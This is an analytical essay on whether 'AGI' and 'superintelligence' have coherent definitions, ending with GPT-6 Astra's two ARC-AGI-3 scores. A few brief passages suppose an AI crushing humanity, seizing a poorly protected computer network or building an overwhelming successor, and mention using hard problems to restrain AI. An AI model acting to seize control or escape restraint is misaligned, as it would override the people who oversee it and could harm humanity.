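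Wolpert accepts part of this, saying that his theorems never recommended treating all problems as equally likely. But showing that some problems are more likely than others doesn't show which algorithm suits the world, because an algorithm does well only to the extent that it matches the problems it is given. Anyone who prefers simple answers is assuming that the world favours them. This is correct, but people who want AGI don't need a learner that works without assumptions. Scientists make the same assumption whenever they expect a pattern to continue.

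*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) presents a result that is harder to dismiss and does not rely on averages. It considers learners that look for patterns in streams of 0s and 1s, and concludes that every learner fails on some tasks at which other learners succeed. For example, for any program that predicts the next digit, we can build a stream in which each digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. That program is wrong every time, but a second program that runs the first and reverses its predictions is right every time. So however orderly the world is, no learner can succeed at every task that some learner can.

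These results rule out a machine that can learn anything. Goertzel had already conceded that no real system would be totally general, and neither Gubrud nor Bostrom required one to be. The theorems also apply to people, who can still run mines and plan battles, so they do not rule out a machine that can do what people do, and Togelius does not claim otherwise. He goes on to ask what AGI could mean in a narrower sense.

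### Are humans general?

Human ability is the obvious narrower standard, but Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that humans are not general either. They say people call humans general because an ordinary educated adult can do so many things, or because humanity can train someone for any task. Both reasons are circular, since they define generality by what humans do and then use humans as the model of it. Evolution fitted people to a limited set of tasks that mattered for survival. Walking feels easier than chess to people, but chess is easier for computers. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, seems good only in comparison with other humans and plays badly by the standard of ordinary chess software.

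The chess example illustrates level of skill more than breadth. Someone who plays passable chess, speaks Portuguese and can hang a door would lose every game to Deep Blue, but she is still the more general of the two. Echolocation, from the same paper, is a better example, because many animals navigate well by echoes and people do not.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the paper's four authors, had made the case in public before. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "a misnomer" because human intelligence is "quite specialized". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he also said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human generality is an illusion. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called this "just plain incorrect" and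 accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any step-by-step procedure, and so could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

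Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so even if they are approximately Turing machines, people can handle only "a tiny sliver" of possible problems.

Neither side's yardstick is much use for measuring generality, because neither specifies which tasks count or what resources the system has to work with. Hassabis's is too easy to satisfy if it only means being able to run any program, since an old home computer with unlimited memory could do that, and nobody calls one generally intelligent. His word "learn" requires more, but how much more depends on the data and time available, which he leaves unlimited. The sliver is a share of all possible functions, almost all of which are the patternless noise that Goldblum and colleagues describe. Mastering a trillion more of them would not make a machine more general in any sense that matters to anyone.

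In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They argue that specialized systems will outperform general ones, and that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. One reason they give is that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

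The energy argument defeats only definitions with an infinite list of tasks. A machine that was second best at both proteins and laundry, behind a specialist in each, would be no less general. SAI's proposers also acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. SAI was meant to fill a gap in the definition of general intelligence, but it has the same gap, because its proposers say they have not yet defined "utility" precisely and leave that to other work. Comparing systems by how fast they learn also requires a list of tasks. If one system learns a language in an hour and surgery in a year, and another does the reverse, somebody has to decide how much each skill counts before saying which adapts faster.

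### A score over all environments

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel, worked out a way to do this weighting with Marcus Hutter in 2007. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

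The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The original no-free-lunch theorem does not apply because the environments are not weighted equally.

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.4 and 0.8.

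| | First environment simpler (K = 1 and 3) | Second environment simpler (K = 3 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | 1/2 and 1/8 | 1/8 and 1/2 |
| **Agent A** | 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475 | 0.1125 + 0.1 = 0.2125 |
| **Agent B** | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45 |

A is the more intelligent agent in one column and B in the other, although neither agent's behaviour has changed. If both environments have complexity K = 2, B leads by 0.3 to 0.275. A one-bit difference in favour of the first environment is enough to put A ahead.

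This is a problem because K, the length of an environment's shortest program, depends on the programming language, or in the theory's terms, the reference machine. In a language with a built-in command for the rules of chess, a chess environment has a very short program. The choice of language matters in Legg and Hutter's formula because K is in the exponent and environments with the shortest programs get most of the weight. Shortening a program by 20 bits multiplies its environment's weight by about a million. Mathematicians often ignore the choice of language because it changes K by no more than a constant, which hardly matters for very long programs.

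In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that for any computable way of behaving, however foolish, some reference machine brings its score on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence as close as one likes to the maximum. On such a machine, the simplest environment punishes any departure from that behaviour for ever. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped devise, is entirely subjective. A defender might insist on a natural reference machine, one not built to favour a particular behaviour, but nobody has found an agreed way to say which machines are natural.

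Some comparisons hold whichever machine is chosen. An agent C that earned 0.95 and 0.85 would beat both A and B whatever the weights, because it does better in each environment. The weights affect the ranking only when each agent does better in some environment. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* doubts, for related reasons, that intelligences can be ranked on a single scale, which is a bigger problem for "superintelligence".

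### Is AGI undefined without a list of tasks?

A preprint from January 2026 tries to turn this dependence into a proof that plain claims about AGI are undefined. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, writes the claim that agent A is an AGI as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

T is a family of tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is the method of scoring performance, and B is the budget of resources such as computing power, memory and time. On this view, "A is an AGI" has no definite meaning unless these four are specified. To qualify, an agent must satisfy nine conditions, including breadth, the ability to transfer what it learns, and robustness to small changes in a task.

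The notation is helpful. Togelius asks whether tying shoelaces or falling in love counts as thinking, how good the result has to be, and how much training, time and money the system may use, which are questions about T, Π and B. The theorems add less than they appear to. To prove that AGI depends on the mix of tasks, Majumdar compares a world whose only task the agent does well with a world whose only task it does badly. This shows a dependence, but the word "general" excludes worlds with only one task. The proof does not show that the verdict would change between two varied and realistic mixes.

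According to a second theorem, "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix can destroy AGI status, but by the theorem's own condition this is true only of an agent already at the limit of permitted failures. If the breadth requirement allows an agent to fail 5% of tasks and it fails 2%, disqualifying it on breadth would require moving more than three percentage points of the weight from tasks it passes to tasks it fails. The theorem against universal robustness has a similar fault, because its proof works only if the permitted failure rate is zero.

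The most ambitious claim is that no computable procedure can certify AGI. It rests on Rice's theorem, which says that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given nontrivial kind of behaviour. But Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's agents must keep within a budget. No general procedure can decide whether a program will ever print "yes", but running the program for a thousand steps shows whether it prints "yes" within that limit. So the theorem probably does not apply. Even if it does, it only rules out a procedure that is right about every conceivable agent, and engineers usually want to know about a particular one.

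This leaves the modest claim that whether a system is general depends on the tasks, the standard and the resources. Unqualified statements about AGI can still be meaningful. "Tall" depends on a comparison group, but people understand each other when they call a basketball player tall, because the group is obvious or any sensible group gives the same answer. In the preprint's account, a speaker can name a range of acceptable task mixes instead of just one. If a system passed on all of them or failed on all of them, that would settle whether it was an AGI.

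### Absent, relative or a matter of degree

Generality seems to be relative and a matter of degree, like being well read. Nobody has read everything, and no organ in the brain makes a person well read. Because there is no official list of books, there may be no fact about which of two readers with different tastes is better read. Yet someone who has read two thousand varied books is well read on any reasonable list, and someone who has read only chess manuals is not. A librarian could have the goal of making a town better read, though at some point she would have to say which books she meant.

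A machine could have generality in this sense. Gopnik points out that abilities trade off against each other, which may limit how well one system can do everything at once, but a system could still be good enough at a great many things. The comparison does not provide a threshold, so someone has to choose how many tasks a system must do, and how well, to be called "AGI".

Two statements from early 2026 show how much depends on that choice. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a commentary in *Nature* in which Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that "by reasonable standards" artificial systems are already generally intelligent. They ask for a reasonable share of what people can do. Hassabis said at Davos that January that current systems were nowhere near, in remarks transcribed in Marcus (2026), *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. He required all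 human cognitive capabilities, including those of Einstein, Picasso and Mozart, and added the physical skills of elite athletes, a standard that no single human has ever met.

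## Does "superintelligence" make sense if intelligence is not a single scale?

Calling a system "superintelligent" describes how widely its abilities extend, as "general" does, but also ranks it above people. Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, seems to require a way to rank minds, and the difficulty of choosing weights in Legg and Hutter's measure suggests that there may be no single correct ranking. Some critics conclude that "superintelligence" is meaningless. Others think the term is meaningful but unlikely to apply to anything.

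### From moves ahead to a mind

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, written when GPT-3 was a leading language model, Venkatesh Rao argues that most talk of superintelligence is nonsense. He starts by noting that a sentence can be easy to read and still mean nothing. "Water is triangular" is grammatical and uses familiar words, but nothing would count as water being triangular. Rao thinks that "general intelligence", "sentience" and "intentionality" usually work this way in popular discussions of AI. He allows that the words may point to something real, and that careful philosophers use some of them well. He suspects that most people arrive at the idea of superintelligence roughly as follows.

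1. They take one feature of intelligence that they can count, such as how many moves ahead a player thinks in the board game Go.
2. They extend it. If a person can think two moves ahead, a machine might think thirty ahead.
3. They turn the number back into a general trait, so that twice as many moves ahead means twice as intelligent.
4. They assume that other traits, such as sentience, are growing at the same time.
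5. They name the imagined owner of all these traits "AGI" or "superintelligence", and begin to reason about how it would behave.

Counting how many moves ahead a player thinks makes sense in Go, but Rao denies that the count is evidence of intelligence in general. His counterexample is a printed bus timetable, which arguably thinks 1,000 moves ahead before it starts to repeat. By the reasoning in step 3, the timetable is "smarter" than anyone who can't memorise it.

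The timetable refutes step 3. However, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* points out that if roadworks force the buses onto another route, the timetable will be wrong and can't correct itself. A Go program changes its plan when its opponent does something unexpected. So the number of moves ahead is a bad measure of intelligence, but there could be better ones. If we counted how often a system gets a result in circumstances its makers didn't foresee, the timetable would score zero.

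### Must there be something it is like to be the system?

Rao also thinks the five steps leave out the entity that has the traits. He says a system can sensibly be called superintelligent only if there is something it is like to be that system. Philosophers use this phrase, which recalls Thomas Nagel's 1974 question about what it is like to be a bat, to mean having experiences. Rao compares a superintelligent GPT without experiences to the novelist Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of the colour blue.

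He is fairly open-minded about what might have experiences. For the sake of argument, he accepts that a robot salamander made by replacing a real salamander's neurons one by one with equivalent circuits might have them. He denies that GPT-3 had experiences, because he thinks text and pictures scraped from the internet aren't about the world in the way an infant's visual field is. A robot with a location and a body it tries to protect would be a better candidate.

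Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote a reply on LessWrong that someone else copied into the comments under the essay without naming him. He asks whether an AI trained in a robot body could understand what is going on, make plans, change them when they fail and invent new technology, leaving aside whether it would have experiences. If it could, he wants to know which of three claims, all of which he rejects, Rao believes: that nobody will ever build it, that it definitely won't want to crush humanity, or that it couldn't if it wanted to.

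His question shows that Rao's requirement could be about meaning or about causes. If it is about the meaning of "superintelligence", it seems mistaken. Everyone could tell that Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov without first settling whether Deep Blue was conscious. Bostrom deliberately left consciousness open, so a system without experiences could fit his definition by outperforming people. Rao can use the word more narrowly, but then his objection doesn't apply to Bostrom.

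Byrnes guesses, with low confidence, that Rao is making a causal claim that only a system with experiences can act effectively in the world. Engineers could partly test this by seeing how much a system trained mainly on text can do. But it is a claim about which systems can exist, not about what "superintelligence" means. Rao himself ends by sketching how someone might build an AI whose experiences go beyond ours, and he puts the chance of getting there at about the chance of discovering that ghosts are real. He could not assign even this very low probability if the idea were meaningless, like the claim that water is triangular.

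Rao's warning about step 4 still stands, since progress in one ability is weak evidence of progress in another.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develop that warning into an objection to what they call the linear model. On this model, all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent, and AI moves along it from narrow systems through human level to superintelligence. Graphs of an "intelligence explosion" also depend on such a line, because intelligence can't be what is growing exponentially if there is no single quantity to put on the vertical axis.

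A single number would again depend on which types of task it covers and how much each one counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give it a very different score. For example, picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear that it belongs in one total with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of what most people's minds do.

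Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some fields, worse than people in others, and prone to odd mistakes even where it is strong. For example, an image-recognition program might be very accurate overall and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that such a mistake proves only that the program has a blind spot, not that it is nowhere near human intelligence, as critics sometimes say. People have blind spots too, as optical illusions show. Chilson and Schwitzgebel borrow from the philosopher Susan Schneider the idea of a "savant system", which far exceeds people at some things and has serious deficits in others. Such a system could be dangerous or useful long before it resembled a person, so anyone waiting for a humanlike AI might be unprepared for it.

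They propose dropping the scheme of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They also think savant systems are much more likely than an AI that outperforms people in virtually all intellectual tasks. The two positions are in tension, since a forecast about superintelligence makes sense only if the word has some meaning.

They make this forecast because they think people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from the brain. Chess is a counterexample, since chess programs work quite unlike a brain and the best players have no hope of winning a match against them. But the forecast becomes more plausible as the number of fields grows. Suppose a system has a 99% chance of beating the best humans in each of 100 independent fields. The chance that it beats them in all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the definition permits up to five exceptions, the chance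 that the system meets it is over 99.9%. Real fields aren't independent, and developers can work on a weakness once they know about it, so these figures only illustrate how much easier "practically every field" is to satisfy than "every field".

### Comparing field by field

A defender of the term "superintelligence" can accept that intelligence is not a single scale, because we can still compare a system with people in each field separately. For example, examiners could give both the system and people separate marks out of 100 in mathematics, medicine and law.

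| | Mathematics | Medicine | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best human in each field** | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| **System X** | 95 | 60 | 99 | 84.7 |
| **System Y** | 95 | 85 | 75 | 85 |

Y beats the best humans in every field. If F is the list of fields, s(f) is the system's score in field f and h(f) is the best human score, the condition that Y meets is

s(f) > h(f) for every f in F

We can check this without adding marks in mathematics to marks in law. X has a higher average than the humans, but it doesn't qualify because the best doctors beat it by 20 marks in medicine. X is a savant system in Schneider's sense.

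X also loses its lead on average if medicine counts for half the total and the other two fields for a quarter each. Y is ahead of the humans whatever the weights, and it stays ahead if the examiners change how they mark. They might, for example, mark the top of the law paper more strictly, so that 75 becomes 72 and 99 becomes 74, while the best human still gets 70. The ranking in law would be the same, but X's average would fall to 76.3, below the humans' 80. Y would still lead in all three fields.

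Comparing intelligence field by field doesn't always produce a ranking. If two AI systems, X and Y, are equally good at mathematics, but Y is better at medicine and X is better at law, there may be no answer to which is more intelligent. Y can still be superintelligent if it is better than humans in every field, just as a house can be taller, wider and deeper than every other house in the street without any agreed formula for size.

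The human row also combines the abilities of different people, since the best mathematician may know very little medicine. Beating the whole row means beating the best person in each subject, which is a much higher standard than doing better overall than any individual.

Suppose we add a fourth field, teaching, in which the best human scores 85 and Y scores 40. Y no longer leads in every field. Whether it leads in "practically every" field depends on how we count fields, even though its abilities stay the same. It now leads in three of four, or 75%. If we count ten branches of mathematics separately, and Y leads in each, it leads in 12 of 13 fields, or 92%. If we instead count the teaching of ten different subjects separately, and Y trails in each, it leads in only 3 of 13, or 23%.

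Merging fields can hide a weakness. If the examiners combined medicine and law into one subject and averaged the marks, X would score 79.5 to the humans' 75 and would seem to lead everywhere. So although comparing field by field avoids having to weight the fields against each other, the same problem can arise within a field. Medicine, for example, includes diagnosis, surgery and talking to frightened patients. Even within one task, such as labelling photographs, a system could make fewer mistakes than people but fail on some photographs that any child would get right, and somebody would have to decide whether it was better at the task.

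Definitions of superintelligence therefore need to specify which fields matter. Bostrom lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of AI, defines ASI as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Both lists include the abilities people worry about most, so a system that met either standard except at judging wine could easily still count as superintelligent, though an exception for teaching would be harder to justify. With these lists, "superintelligence" has some clear cases and some unclear ones, so the term is vague but not ill-formed.

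### How much is "much"?

Y leads the humans by only five marks in each subject, but Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to be *much* smarter. We can't tell from the ordering alone whether five marks is a lot. On an easy paper, five marks might separate a careless candidate from a careful one, while on a hard paper they might represent a problem that nobody had ever solved. Marks also have a maximum, so if the best human already has 90 out of 100 in mathematics, no system can lead by more than ten, however able it is. The examiners would need to set a harder paper to find out how much better it is.

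In some fields, people can measure a lead by results. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. In other fields, people could measure how much longer a person needs than an AI to produce equally good work, or how many people it takes. Nobody has a comparable measure for general wisdom, and even good measures don't convert exactly between fields, so a 400-point lead in chess has no exact equivalent in surgery.

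*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, deals with this by defining its terms by who can compete with an AI. It calls an AI "superhuman" if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, though top humans may still win at a few tasks. It reserves "superintelligent" for an AI that no individual or real group of people can compete with in any practically important domain. In the example, Y might be superhuman, but it would not be superintelligent if a team of mathematicians could score 97.

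"Unable to compete" is still not exact, but a large margin makes the clear cases easier to recognise. According to the supplement, computers did not reach human level at chess on any particular day, but they had clearly passed it by the time they could crush the world champion. The word "much" has the same effect, though it also makes the threshold harder to locate. It is a fairly good word for a warning or a long-term ambition, but a bad one for a contract that has to take effect on a certain date.

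Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about the graphs, because "twice as intelligent" has no clear meaning without a unit. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is less vulnerable to this objection because it needs each machine to be better than its designer in only one field, machine design. That doesn't guarantee that the improvements will be large or fast.

### A faster von Neumann

Byrnes also gives an example that doesn't mention intelligence as a quantity. In it, engineers eventually build an AI that runs essentially the same algorithms as the adult brain of John von Neumann, a 20th-century mathematician whose work ranged from quantum theory to the design of computers. The AI runs 100 times faster than his brain and can copy itself. It could do 40 years of thinking in less than five months, and a thousand copies could together do 100,000 years of thinking in one year.

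This description is a good reply to the claim that the idea of something much more capable than a human is incoherent. It starts from a person who existed and changes only his speed and the number of copies. Such a system may be impossible to build, but the idea is easy to understand. Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, defines terms for such systems. A "speed superintelligence" does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A "collective superintelligence" consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current system. A "quality superintelligence" is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

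The example doesn't show that a fast von Neumann would beat the best humans in practically every field. He might get much the same marks as the original in an exam with no time limit. He would gain most where time is short or where a century of private study helps. He would gain least where he never had much talent or where progress depends on events he can't speed up. A week-long laboratory experiment would feel to him like nearly two years. Copies of him could run other experiments in the meantime, but they would need more laboratories.

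### Problems that are hard for everyone

More speed may also achieve very little on problems that are mathematically hard. Keith Adams, a software engineer, would rather people discussed those problems than intelligence. In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence or calculate its limits, because no solid concept in computer science or mathematics corresponds to it. Legg and Hutter's formula is an attempt at one, but it depends on the choice of reference machine, which rather supports him. Using the word in an abbreviation such as "ASI" only makes it sound more technical.

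"Hardness", by contrast, has a definition in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires as it gets larger. One of Keith Adams's examples is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. If the distance between two cities is the same in both directions, the number of possible trips through n cities is

(n − 1)! / 2

For 10 cities there are 181,440 trips, and for 20 there are about 61 million billion. Someone who checked every trip 100 times faster could handle 21 cities in the time 20 used to take, but not 22. There are much better methods than checking every trip, but nobody knows one that is efficient for every list. Most experts believe none exists, although they have not proved it. If they are right, no superintelligence could find one. Cryptographers already rely on problems they believe to be hard, and Keith Adams suggests that engineers could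 use such problems to restrain AI.

This usefully corrects stories in which a superintelligence can compute anything, but it has less effect on the word itself. The hardness of a problem limits people too, and superintelligence describes the solver rather than the problem. A delivery company only needs a better route than its competitors use, not the shortest possible one. A system could beat every human planner without solving the general problem, just as Y can beat every human mathematician without getting full marks.

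### "Believing in superintelligence"

People who discuss the risks of AI often ask whether somebody "believes in superintelligence". Some of them dislike the question because it combines several claims and treats the answer as a sign of which side someone is on. The claims are, among others, that a mind far more capable than any human is possible, that someone will build one soon, that each increase in intelligence will keep bringing large increases in power, and that new technology would then arrive in years instead of decades. Someone could think such a mind is possible but a century away, or expect one soon but think that slow experiments will hold it back.

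The discussion of *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* shows how people use "superintelligence" to mean different things. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to become like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". One commenter says that such a country is a superintelligence, so Amodei plainly believes in it. The post's author replies that he means something else by the word, and admits that he is "sloppily" using it for a bundle of beliefs, including that vast differences in intelligence can quickly produce results that look like magic. Another commenter suggests saying instead that Amodei expects superintelligence to have less impact than the author does.

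That wording is better because it identifies what the two sides disagree about. In an interview quoted in the discussion, Amodei speaks of "diminishing returns to intelligence". He thinks chess and Go leave room for extremely high skill, but that progress in biology also requires people to try things in the world and get medicines approved. He doubts a "Machine God" would be much more effective at such work than 100 million geniuses. His critics answer that people already differ greatly in ability although their brains are all small and use little power, so the point at which extra intelligence stops helping may be far above human level. The two sides could argue about how many experiments it takes to develop a drug without using the word "superintelligence".

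The word "superintelligence" has become weaker, partly because companies use it in their marketing. Some people now apply it to systems that are excellent at certain coding tasks and unreliable at others. By that standard Deep Blue, or even a pocket calculator, might qualify, although hardly anyone used to call either a superintelligence. One proposal is to accept the looser uses of the word and say "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI overwhelmingly smarter than humanity as a whole. The phrase is deliberately clumsy, in the hope that nobody will use it for anything weaker.

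The longer name makes clear that the comparison is with humanity, not with the best individual. But "overwhelming" is hard to apply, because whether an AI can overwhelm people depends on their defences as well as its abilities. The same system might seize control of a badly protected computer network but fail to seize a well-protected one. An AI that is only moderately superhuman might also build an overwhelming one if it obtained enough computing power, so people who wanted to prevent that would need to guard the computers before any overwhelming superintelligence existed.

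## Do the published definitions of AGI pick out the same systems?

Anyone who defines AGI has to choose which tasks count, how much each one counts, how good the results must be and what resources the system may use. Majumdar's formula leaves these four choices open, and the best-known definitions make them so differently that the same system can be an AGI under one definition and fall far short under another.

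### Work, levels, learning and breadth

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI researcher Nils Nilsson had proposed a similar standard in 2005, before OpenAI existed. His "employment test" would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that programs can do acceptably (quoted in Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, *Unsocial Intelligence*, 2024).

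Nilsson counted jobs, but the charter's "most" could also mean most work as measured by pay. Suppose a town has ten cleaners who earn £20,000 each and two lawyers who earn £150,000 each. A program that could replace both lawyers would do 17% of the jobs but 60% of the work as measured by pay. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, counts by pay. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes his "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes for a job if it gets hired without revealing that it is an AI. His milestone is passing for half of all "money-weighted" jobs. Fletcher and Khan add that "outperform humans" could mean beating the best person at each task, a random person or an average one.

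*Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), deals with this by using a scale. An "Emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one is in the top 10%, an "Exceptional" one is in the top 1%, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A general system reaches a level if it performs that well at most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Skilled adults are people who have the skill in question, so an AI's English prose is compared with that of fluent writers. A general system at the top level counts as ASI. This is a looser standard than Bostrom's, which requires superiority in practically every field.

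Morris and colleagues also place other people's definitions on their scale, some of them far apart. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models already had "the most important parts of AGI". They pointed out that the models could discuss a wide range of topics, carry out many tasks, work in several languages and pick up a new task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues put this definition at Emerging, Shane Legg's (a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do) at Competent, and OpenAI's at Exceptional. The last placement is debatable, since a system might outperform the typical worker at most jobs without being in the top 1% at any of them. But even if OpenAI's definition belongs at Competent, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's is still a level lower.

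François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong measure of intelligence, because developers can produce it at a task they know about in advance by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills. A fair comparison therefore has to control for the system's built-in knowledge, its practice, and how far the new situations differ from that practice. To keep built-in knowledge equal, he proposes tests that assume only what people seem to be born with, such as a sense of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

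Chollet treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, always relative to a range of tasks. He compares it to physical fitness. A fit person can climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball, none of which human bodies evolved to do, but would soon die on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Chollet concludes that AGI in an absolute, universal sense is a "conceptually unsound" goal, but he thinks it may be possible to match human learning across the range of things humans do.

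*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all of it. This seems right. A surgeon who needed twenty years to become excellent is still excellent, and a patient would prefer her to a quick learner on his first day. Chollet's definition measures the beginner's efficiency at learning, while the charter measures the surgeon's skill.

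### How the ten-domain score works

The most detailed definition is a scoring scheme. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. One version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six, including smell, touch and bodily movement, and made ten domains from the rest.

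The score is the sum of ten domains, each worth 10 points split among smaller tests. Reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding other people's states of mind, 1 for planning and 1 for working out unstated rules from feedback. GPT-5 got 7 of these 10 points, losing 2 on induction and 1 on unstated rules.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
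| **General knowledge** | 8 | 9 |
| **Reading and writing** | 6 | 10 |
| **Mathematics** | 4 | 10 |
| **Reasoning on new problems** | 0 | 7 |
| **Working memory** | 2 | 4 |
| **Storing long-term memories** | 0 | 0 |
| **Retrieving long-term memories** | 4 | 4 |
| **Vision** | 0 | 4 |
| **Hearing** | 0 | 6 |
| **Speed** | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero for storage, which means neither could, for example, summarise the ending of a user's novel a day after reading it.

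Weighting the domains equally assumes that the theory's way of dividing up the mind is also a good guide to what matters. Memory gets 30 points because it takes up three domains, while understanding other people's states of mind gets 2 because it is part of another domain. GPT-5 would score about 68% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together made up half the total weight, but about 46% if they made up a tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

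Adding up points also assumes that strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% while being unable to store any new long-term memories, and recommend publishing the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

AGI(p) = (average of sᵢ^p)^(1/p)

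Here sᵢ is the score in domain i, and a lower p penalises uneven scores more heavily. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Averaging the results for p between −1 and 1 gives GPT-5 only 24% and GPT-4 7%.

Fourati is right that a mind with no lasting memory is worse off than the ordinary average suggests, but the 24% figure is unreliable. A single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number, and the result depends on which number. With the scores in the table, replacing GPT-5's zero with a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while replacing it with 1% gives about 39%, even though such a small difference in memory shouldn't change anyone's view of GPT-5.

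The weights affect how far away AGI looks, but the threshold for AGI doesn't depend on them or on which of Fourati's averages is used. A system with full marks in every domain scores 100% in every case.

Well-educated adults might not score 100% themselves. The sample questions cover the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, Iran's Guardian Council, and contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% represents mastery of every tested area, and that a college degree is not enough. So the test is stricter than the one-sentence definition it is supposed to make precise.

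### GPT-6 Astra and two test scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation runs this benchmark, the third in a series that grew out of Chollet's ideas. It puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the aim itself (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). When the benchmark came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1% and humans scored 100% (Harvey, 2026, *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*).

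ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, which differ because of the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes on its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model select which notes to carry forward. It scored 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter" harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The Provider Adapter run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run.

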